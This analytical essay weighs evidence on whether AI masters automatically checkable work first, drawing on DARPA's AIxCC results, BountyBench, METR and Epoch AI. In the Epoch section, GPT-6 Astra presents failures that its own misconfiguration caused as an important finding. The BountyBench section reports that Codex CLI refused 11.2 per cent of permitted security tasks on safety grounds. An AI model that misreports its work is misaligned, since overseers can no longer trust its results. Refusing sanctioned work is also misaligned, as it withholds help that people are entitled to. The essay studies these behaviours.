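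The invalid reports were wrong in different ways. DARPA's *Very Normal, Everything Is Fine V3*, the official page for a curl challenge, describes one as "wildly incorrect". That report pointed to the code that handles ordinary web traffic, but the planted flaw was in an invented protocol. For the libexif report, DARPA reused the details of a different flaw that was no longer in the code. The other three invalid reports concerned Wireshark.

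Under DARPA's guide to the final, every correct report would describe a crash that a harness could reach and a sanitizer would detect. A CRS therefore had to determine whether such a crash was possible, which makes the task a poor stand-in for security work that nobody can check automatically, such as judging a hospital's access rules.

A CRS could also get strong evidence that a report was right by finding a PoV that triggered the described flaw. But no test could prove a report wrong, because failing to find a crash might only mean that the CRS hadn't searched long enough.

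### Matching a crash or trusting a model

The teams dealt with this in different ways:

- Team Atlanta, Trail of Bits and all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain looked for a PoV that matched the report. They answered "correct" if they found one and otherwise usually gave no answer. FuzzingBrain could also answer "correct" on a language model's judgement alone.
- Shellphish, 42-b3yond-6ug and Lacrosse asked a language model to judge the report and submitted either answer. If the model was uncertain, 42-b3yond-6ug's system looked for a matching PoV.
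- Theori compared each report with its list of suspected bugs. It first answered "incorrect" if nothing matched, then changed the answer if new evidence appeared. Every change counted as an inaccurate submission.

Zhang and colleagues report these results for five of the teams:

| Team | Main evidence | Right answers | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42-b3yond-6ug | Model's judgement | 10 of 13 | 9.7 |
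| Shellphish | Model's judgement | 9 of 13 | 8.5 |
| all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain | Matching PoV | 7 of 7 | 6.2 |
| Team Atlanta | Matching PoV | 6 of 8 | 6.0 |
| Trail of Bits | Matching PoV | 1 of 1 | 1.0 |

Lacrosse scored nothing on this task. Theori must have got at least five reports right, because Carney's slides give it 4.97 points before penalties and each answer was worth at most 1.

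FuzzingBrain itself claims an accuracy of "over 80%", not 100 per cent. That figure may be the share of the eight valid reports that it confirmed, which would be 88 per cent.

The teams that relied mainly on PoVs got 14 of their 16 answers right, or 88 per cent. The two that relied on a model's judgement got 19 of 26, or 73 per cent. The search claim predicts a gap in this direction, but if the two methods were equally accurate and all the answers independent, a gap at least this large in favour of PoVs would still appear about one time in four. The two groups also answered different questions, because the teams using PoVs mostly skipped reports they couldn't confirm.

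The scoring rewarded teams that answered every SARIF report. The team 42-b3yond-6ug made three mistakes and still earned the most SARIF points, because an unanswered report earned nothing and a few wrong answers lowered the score only slightly. An answer also lost value while a team waited for a PoV, and teams submitted their assessments, on average, after about 6 per cent of the available time.

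However, a score of ten out of 13 does not convincingly demonstrate judgement. A system that always answered "correct" would have scored eight, and one that flipped a coin for each report would have scored ten or more about 4.6 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one of two coin-flipping teams would score that high is about 9 per cent.

A system that answered "correct" for every full scan and "incorrect" for every delta scan would have equalled the best score, ten right answers out of 13, without reading the reports. This is because all five invalid reports came with delta-scan challenges, while five of the eight valid ones came with full scans. No team could have known this in advance, and there is no sign that any system used it. But with so few reports, a rule based on an accidental pattern can score as well as the best CRS.

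Team Atlanta's CRS mistakenly matched PoVs to two invalid reports, which shows that a working PoV does not prove that a report is valid. Each invalid report came with a challenge that also contained a planted flaw, so a CRS could have a working PoV for a different flaw from the one in the report. (No team scored with a PoV in the curl challenge, so the mistakes probably concerned libexif or Wireshark.) Running the PoV shows that a crash is real, but the CRS still has to decide whether the report describes that crash. Team Atlanta used a language model for this comparison, while Trail of Bits used fixed rules that compared the file, function and line numbers in the report with those in the crash.

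### Patches without a PoV

A CRS that patches a flaw without a PoV can build the software and run any tests it has, but it can't confirm that the patch stops a crash. It also lacks the crash report from a PoV, which often shows where to look. If patches are worse without a PoV, the cause could be the missing check, the missing crash report or both.

Theori, all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain and Lacrosse accepted this risk. Besides delaying such patches, they limited how many they submitted for each challenge.

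| Team | Where the CRS looked for flaws | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Theori | The code change and static-analysis alerts | Delay, and a look at its record with PoV-based patches |
| all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain | Static-analysis alerts and a model's ranking of likely flaws | Delay, brief fuzzing and a model's review |
| Lacrosse | The code change | Delay |

Some of these patches worked, including three for real flaws and the three that Team Atlanta credited to Theori. Some of the same patches may be in both groups.

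The three teams also had the lowest overall accuracy. According to Carney's slides, 43 to 54 per cent of their submissions were correct, compared with 89 to 95 per cent for the other four. These figures cover every type of submission, so they don't isolate the effect of having a check. Many of Theori's errors were PoVs that failed to reproduce a crash, and duplicate patches also lowered the rates. Lacrosse's 43 per cent is consistent with three correct submissions out of seven. A team willing to submit patches it can't test may also take more risks with other submissions, so the low accuracy could come from the team's strategy as much as from the missing PoVs.

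In DARPA's announcement, Carney reports seeing evidence that finding a vulnerability may help a CRS patch it where other ways of generating code struggle. This fits the search claim, but the announcement doesn't include the evidence or specify whether the benefit came from testing the patch or from knowing where the flaw was.

Repairing a flaw without a PoV for it also does not always show that a CRS could work without PoVs. Three systems repaired shadowsocks-libev flaws for which they had no PoV, but two of them could write patches only in response to a PoV, so they must have started from a PoV for another of the five overflows.

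### Bundles with and without a PoV

Bundles offer a closer comparison, because in each one a CRS claimed that two or three items concerned the same flaw. The CRS could test a pairing of a PoV and a patch by running the patched program on the PoV, but it would have needed the PoV that the organizers had withheld to test a pairing of a patch and a SARIF report.

| Items in the bundle | Correct |
|---|---|
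| PoV and patch | 79 of 85 |
| PoV and SARIF report | 1 of 1 |
| PoV, patch and SARIF report | 10 of 10 |
| Patch and SARIF report | 1 of 3 |

Of the 96 bundles that included a PoV, 90 (94 per cent) were correct, compared with one of the three that did not. If bundles of a patch and a SARIF report were as likely to be correct as bundles of a PoV and a patch, at least two out of three would fail only about 1.4 per cent of the time.

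That calculation does not account for which team made the mistakes. The one success came from Theori, and both failures came from all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain. Only six of that team's nine bundles of a PoV and a patch were correct. At that rate, two failures in a row would happen about 11 per cent of the time.

The failures are also weak evidence of how well a system can match a patch to a report. Seven of the eight incorrect bundles failed because the patch didn't work, so at least one of FuzzingBrain's two failures had this cause. An untested patch is more likely to be wrong, as the search claim predicts, but three bundles are far too few to estimate how much more likely.

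### Challenges without harnesses

The five unscored challenges could have provided a stronger contrast. The organizers supplied no harness for them, so a CRS had no ready-made way to trigger a crash. The challenges covered the FreeRTOS kernel (an operating system for small devices), the network software lwIP, the encryption library OpenSSL, and two Java projects, jt808 and sms4j.

DARPA set up a separate address where a CRS could submit whatever it produced for challenges without harnesses, and promised not to run these challenges at the same time as scored ones. But the work had no budget of its own, and the teams seem to have prepared little for it. Only one of FuzzingBrain's 23 strategies was for such challenges.

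No results for the five challenges appear to have been published. DARPA's *Open Source Archive*, the competition's public collection of software and data, links to the seven systems, the scoring software and SHERPA, a tool that generates harnesses, but it lists no results for these challenges. Carney's slides include them in the total of 53 challenges but do not report what the systems did on them, and Zhang and colleagues leave them out of their analysis.

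Even a published success might have shown that a CRS could build a check rather than work without one, because a CRS that wrote its own harness could then have searched for crashes as usual. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future competitions should require systems to generate harnesses.

### Difficulty and reward

Comparisons between answers that a CRS could test and answers it couldn't mostly support the search claim. But the tasks also differed in difficulty, and in two challenges difficulty seems to have mattered more than whether the CRS could test its answer.

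One comparison comes from the curl challenge with the "wildly incorrect" SARIF report. No system produced a PoV for its planted flaw, which was behind a series of bit operations. Yet one team scored with a patch, almost certainly written without a working PoV. A CRS could have tested a PoV completely and a patch only partly, but the patch was easier because it didn't require predicting the bytes that curl would expect.

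In the full scan of POI, by contrast, five teams produced PoVs but no team produced a successful patch. DARPA described two of the five flaws as backdoors with simple fixes, but expected the PoVs to require fairly deep knowledge of Excel's file formats or a library that generates such files. The organizers' expectations about difficulty therefore did not reliably predict what the systems would achieve. The scan also effectively lacked the strongest patching team, Team Atlanta, which failed on the POI challenges.

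A patch was also worth six times as much as a SARIF assessment, so a team with limited time had good reason to work on patching first. Weak results on SARIF reports may partly reflect how little effort the task received.

A laboratory experiment could remove most of these differences by running two versions of each repair agent that Zhang and colleagues tested on the 63 planted flaws. Both versions would get the crash reports, but only one could replay the PoVs. The flaw, the model and the initial clue would then be the same, so any difference in patch quality would come from the check. The original runs cost about $341 in language-model fees, and reviewing the patches took two person-weeks.

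## Studies that compare automatic checks with human judgement

A direct test of the order claim, that AI masters more checkable tasks first, would have to include flaws that never cause a crash.

### What a direct test would need

Suppose researchers plant 80 flaws in a hospital's records software. Forty of them crash the program when triggered. The other 40 never do, including one that lets any nurse open any patient's record. The same AI system then searches the same code for both kinds, with the same budget for each.

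The crashing flaws and the logic flaws should be equally hard to find. The researchers could time security experts as they look for the flaws, then pair each crashing flaw with a logic flaw that took about as long to find. The experts would have to read the code without using a fuzzer or sanitizer. Those tools help mainly with crashing flaws, so using them would make crashing flaws look easier to find than they are. The researchers would then pair them with easier logic flaws, which would hide the advantage they want to measure.

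A model's familiarity with a type of flaw also matters. CSET points out that most flaws discovered each year are variants of known ones, and considers language models well suited to these because the models generalize from patterns in their training data. That data may include thousands of descriptions of buffer overflows and very few of mistakes in hospital access rules. A model could then do better on overflows because they are more familiar, whether or not they are easier to check.

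Experts would grade each finding from a written report with the crash output removed, without knowing whether a person or an AI wrote it. Some reports should come from human experts, because graders make mistakes and disagree with each other. If the graders accept only 80 per cent of the human experts' reports, an AI that has 75 per cent of its reports accepted is close to the human standard.

The researchers would then repeat the test with several generations of models. The table shows invented results for two possible outcomes.

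| Model generation | Crashing flaws found | Other flaws found, if the order claim is right | Other flaws found, if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 5% | 20% |
| Second | 50% | 15% | 50% |
| Third | 90% | 40% | 85% |
| Fourth | 95% | 85% | 95% |

If mastery means finding at least 80 per cent of the flaws of a given kind, the third generation of the AI is the first to master flaws that cause crashes. If the claim that AI masters these flaws before others is right, it masters the other flaws one generation later. If the claim is wrong, it masters both kinds in the same generation. Mastering the other flaws first would be even stronger evidence against the claim.

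In the third column, the gap between the two groups grows from 15 points to 50, then shrinks to 10 because the AI has few crashing flaws left to find. A widening gap therefore supports the order claim, but later narrowing doesn't refute it.

Both of the last two columns would refute the stronger form of the thesis that some people hold, that AI will make little progress on work that has no automatic check.

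Switching the sanitizer off for some of the searches would help show whether any gap came from the check itself or from how companies had trained the models.

Nobody appears to have published a study with all these features, but several have some of them.

### Logic flaws with a hand-written check

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025; a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who studied AIxCC) is a benchmark built from bug bounties, the rewards that organizations pay outsiders for reporting flaws. It contains 40 flaws from 25 real software systems, with bounties from $10 to $30,485. The flaws cover nine of the ten categories on a widely used list of web security risks, so many are unlike the memory errors in AIxCC.

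The benchmark has three tasks, all with automatic checks.

| Task | Information about the flaw | What passes |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Little or none | An attack that breaks a basic condition of the running system, or that works on the current version and fails on at least one repaired version |
| Exploit | The original bounty report | An attack that works on the current version and fails on the repaired one |
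| Patch | The original bounty report | A repair that stops the known attack and keeps the system's other tests passing |

A flaw in Lunary, a platform for AI developers, lets one customer delete another's project because the code deletes projects by number without checking whether the user has permission. No sanitizer would report an error, but Zhang, Ji and colleagues wrote a program that checks whether the victim's project is still in the database.

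In a successful Detect attempt, an agent logged in as two users, used one account to delete the other user's project, and confirmed that the project was gone. A successful patch added a condition that limited the deletion command to projects in the user's own organization.

An AI agent can therefore find a flaw in access rules, at least when the rule is obvious. Almost any developer would agree that strangers shouldn't delete each other's projects, so the agent could work out the rule for itself. An agent could test access to a hospital's records just as easily, but it would need to know the hospital's policy to recognize a flaw.

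The benchmark's researchers describe turning such flaws into checkable tasks as highly labour-intensive. They had to set up servers and databases, reproduce each attack by hand, and write missing patches. Even then, the Detect check mostly detects flaws that somebody had already reported. An agent that found a new access flaw would get credit only if its attack also broke one of the system's basic conditions or failed on one of the repaired versions.

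The results for the other two tasks don't follow a simple rule that more checkable work is easier:

| Agent | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex CLI | 32.5% | 90% |
| Claude Code | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Three agents built by the researchers | 40–67.5% | 45–60% |

In the Lunary example, the agent writing an attack received the program that would judge it, while the agent writing a patch did not. Codex CLI and Claude Code did far better on patches than on attacks, although the search claim alone predicts the opposite. This is probably because both products were designed for editing code. Codex CLI also refused to attempt 11.2 per cent of its tasks on safety grounds, which could account for part of the gap between its patch and attack results. Claude Code never refused and still had a gap of 30 percentage points.

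The patch scores may also be too high. A patch only had to stop the known attack and pass the available tests, and expert reviewers often rejected AIxCC patches that had met a similar standard. Without a similar review, nobody can tell how many of Claude Code's 35 passing patches a maintainer would accept.

Detect and Exploit both have an automatic check, but Detect is much harder. The agents completed Detect tasks worth $5,855 in bounties. When the researchers told them the general type of weakness, the total rose to $10,275. With the full report, which turns the task into Exploit, the best agent succeeded on 27 of the 40 flaws. Dollar totals are a crude measure because one large bounty can dominate them, but the extra information clearly made a large difference.

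All these agents date from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The comparison also doesn't include a group of flaws that have no automatic check. BountyBench is good evidence that people can write automatic checks for some logic flaws, but much weaker evidence about how AI would do without those checks.

### From unconfirmed reports to a backlog

AI-generated bug reports sent to real projects offer a rougher comparison. *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal*, a blog post about changes in AI security work, describes how people in 2025 asked a chatbot to look for bugs in a file and write a report, usually without running anything. This sometimes worked very well, but most of the reports described bugs that nobody could reproduce, and these reports flooded bounty programs.

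The post contrasts this with a newer method that uses four agents in turn:

1. One reads the code file by file and lists hundreds of possible flaws.
2. Another tries to find an input that reaches each suspicious place, and runs the program to check.
3. A third tries to turn those inputs into crashes.
4. A fourth tries to develop the crashes into working attacks.

Most of the suspected bugs fail the checks, and maintainers receive only the ones that the agents have demonstrated. This fits the search claim well, but the models also improved between 2025 and 2026, so the checks don't fully explain the result. The method is less useful for a broken access rule, which may never cause a crash for the third agent to find.

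Little public data has appeared so far in 2026 on how often AI finds logic flaws. A useful study would give the number of suspected logic flaws an AI system reported, the number the maintainers accepted, and the same two numbers for crashes in the same projects.

Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI may offer only limited evidence of how maintainers judge such findings, because few entries have a recorded fix. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) covers a critical review of the ledger by the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers. Only about 4 per cent of the 5,083 therefore had a recorded fix.

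That figure is weak evidence of whether the other findings are real. Suppose a project receives 100 valid reports and its volunteers can fix five a week. After a month they have fixed about 20, and 80 per cent of the reports remain open although every one is correct. Maintainers may also wait for a scheduled release, or leave a minor flaw until they have fixed worse ones. The right measure of accuracy is the share of reports that maintainers accept among those they have decided on.

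Maintainers also had many other reports to handle. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, described a spike in disclosed vulnerabilities after Anthropic's Claude Mythos model arrived.

The backlog shows that work can pile up where people have to make decisions. The thesis predicts a similar pattern, but the cause may be a shortage of maintainers rather than any weakness of AI at repairing flaws. Even if AI systems wrote perfect patches for all 4,866 flaws, people would still have to review and release them.

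### Passing tests and satisfying maintainers

Studies of ordinary programming can compare an automatic check with human judgement on the same piece of work, so they don't need to match two tasks for difficulty.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has compared automatic checks with human judgement twice. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), it gave 18 real tasks from open-source projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model's code passed the maintainers' tests on 38 per cent of the tasks, but none of it could be merged into the project without further work. The code often lacked adequate documentation or tests of its own.

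A larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), used SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark in which AI systems fix problems from real projects and the fixes are checked with existing tests. METR asked maintainers of some of those projects to review AI-written fixes. The maintainers would have rejected about half of those that had passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. This rate is similar to the rejection rates in the manual review of patches for AIxCC's planted flaws.

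The study also covered models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, so it could compare trends. The share of changes that maintainers would accept seemed to rise more slowly than the share that passed the tests, though METR considered this result only suggestive. If it holds up, the widening gap would favour the order claim.

A human programmer can usually revise a change after a maintainer comments on it, but the AI systems in this study were not given the chance. METR therefore did not conclude that the systems were unable to meet the maintainers' standards. Some of the gap may exist because the systems were not given instructions such as a project's style preferences.

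### Office work graded by hand

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports results from October on how well AI does the work of Epoch AI's employees, including coding, graphic design and planning research projects. Epoch graded each model's output against the standard it expects of human employees, using a list of requirements for each task. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average.

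Epoch would have rejected the output or sent it back for revision in every task, so a score of 65 per cent does not mean that the models could take over 65 per cent of the work. The models may also have met mostly the easier requirements. They could suggest promising research directions, for example, but struggled to turn them into practical experiments.

In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Recognizing the mistake required asking whether the result made sense, because the code had run and an automatic check that looked only for a completed analysis could have passed the work.

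Hong and colleagues found that models generally did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended tasks that involve judgement. This is useful evidence for the order claim because Epoch graded both kinds of work by hand, so easier grading can't explain the difference. But Epoch did not match the tasks for difficulty, and AI companies may have put more effort into coding.

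Basic chart-making is evidence to the contrary. Epoch removed it from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates this step. A person had to decide whether the charts were acceptable, so AI did not need an automatic check to reach the required standard. Removing tasks that AI has mastered also lowers the average score and makes progress look slower than it is.

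In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six models tested in a November follow-up met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's model improved by 17 points from one version to the next, while OpenAI's didn't improve.

The two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results, even though the quality of their work differs greatly. This is a good reason not to treat a high score on automatically graded tasks as a measure of general ability. But Fable's rise is hard to reconcile with the strong form of the thesis, because it happened on work that Epoch graded by hand.

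The remaining failures were often failures of judgement. In research tasks, Hong found that models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by humans. This is a problem for replacing human graders with AI, because a system that can't recognize better work has little to guide its next attempt.

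### Is the gap widening?

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers.

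METR also tested work that is harder to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability and METR researchers graded the designs. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

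Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful. But it also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR's grades suggest a more favourable view than the first statement does. They also show progress without an automatic check, which the strong form of the thesis does not predict.

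It is much harder to tell whether the gap is widening, because METR's two measures have different units. A horizon can double from 10 hours to 20, but nobody can calculate how many doublings separate "clearly below" from "borderline above". These grades would look the same whether the AI was improving at test design as fast as at programming or much more slowly.

The trend on checkable tasks is also more certain than the exact horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but one plausible kind of error could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. A fair comparison would need an equally stable trend for hard-to-score work, and METR's Matt Putz expects such trends to remain difficult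 to establish.

Another approach is to compare benchmarks with what AI does inside the companies that build it. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) does this with data from OpenAI and Google on the horizon, the length of task that models complete 80 per cent of the time. Horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found for its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the estimates predicted.

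A widening gap of this kind would support the order claim if checking explained it. But the longer horizons are extrapolations, and internal work differs from benchmarks in many ways. For example, an employee's request may be vague or depend on conversations the model never saw, even if the final code comes with good tests. Researchers disagree about how to interpret the difference.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The order claim predicts this pattern, but the essay announces a new research organization and sets out its view of AI, so it is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. They also expect human and organizational change to limit AI's effects more than AI's capabilities do. If so, slow adoption of AI for open-ended work is weak evidence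 that AI does it badly, since people may need longer to learn when to trust the results.

There is better evidence that progress on checkable work has sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI notes that companies have targeted these fields, and that automatic checks make them well suited to reinforcement learning. It also warns that progress may not have sped up on tasks that are harder to check, though it did not measure a slower trend on them.

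A fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no clear acceleration. The benchmark tests models on unusual machine-learning problems and grades their solutions automatically, so automatic grading alone was apparently not enough to accelerate progress. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on tasks like these, where a model works without external tools. Epoch AI also had too little earlier data to detect a change reliably.

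In July 2026, Epoch AI introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether AI can learn from experience, and found that models struggled. A game has written rules and a clear result, so it should be one of the easier tasks to check. If AI masters this game only after some kinds of open-ended office work, that will be another small but clear exception to the pattern of AI mastering easily checked tasks first.
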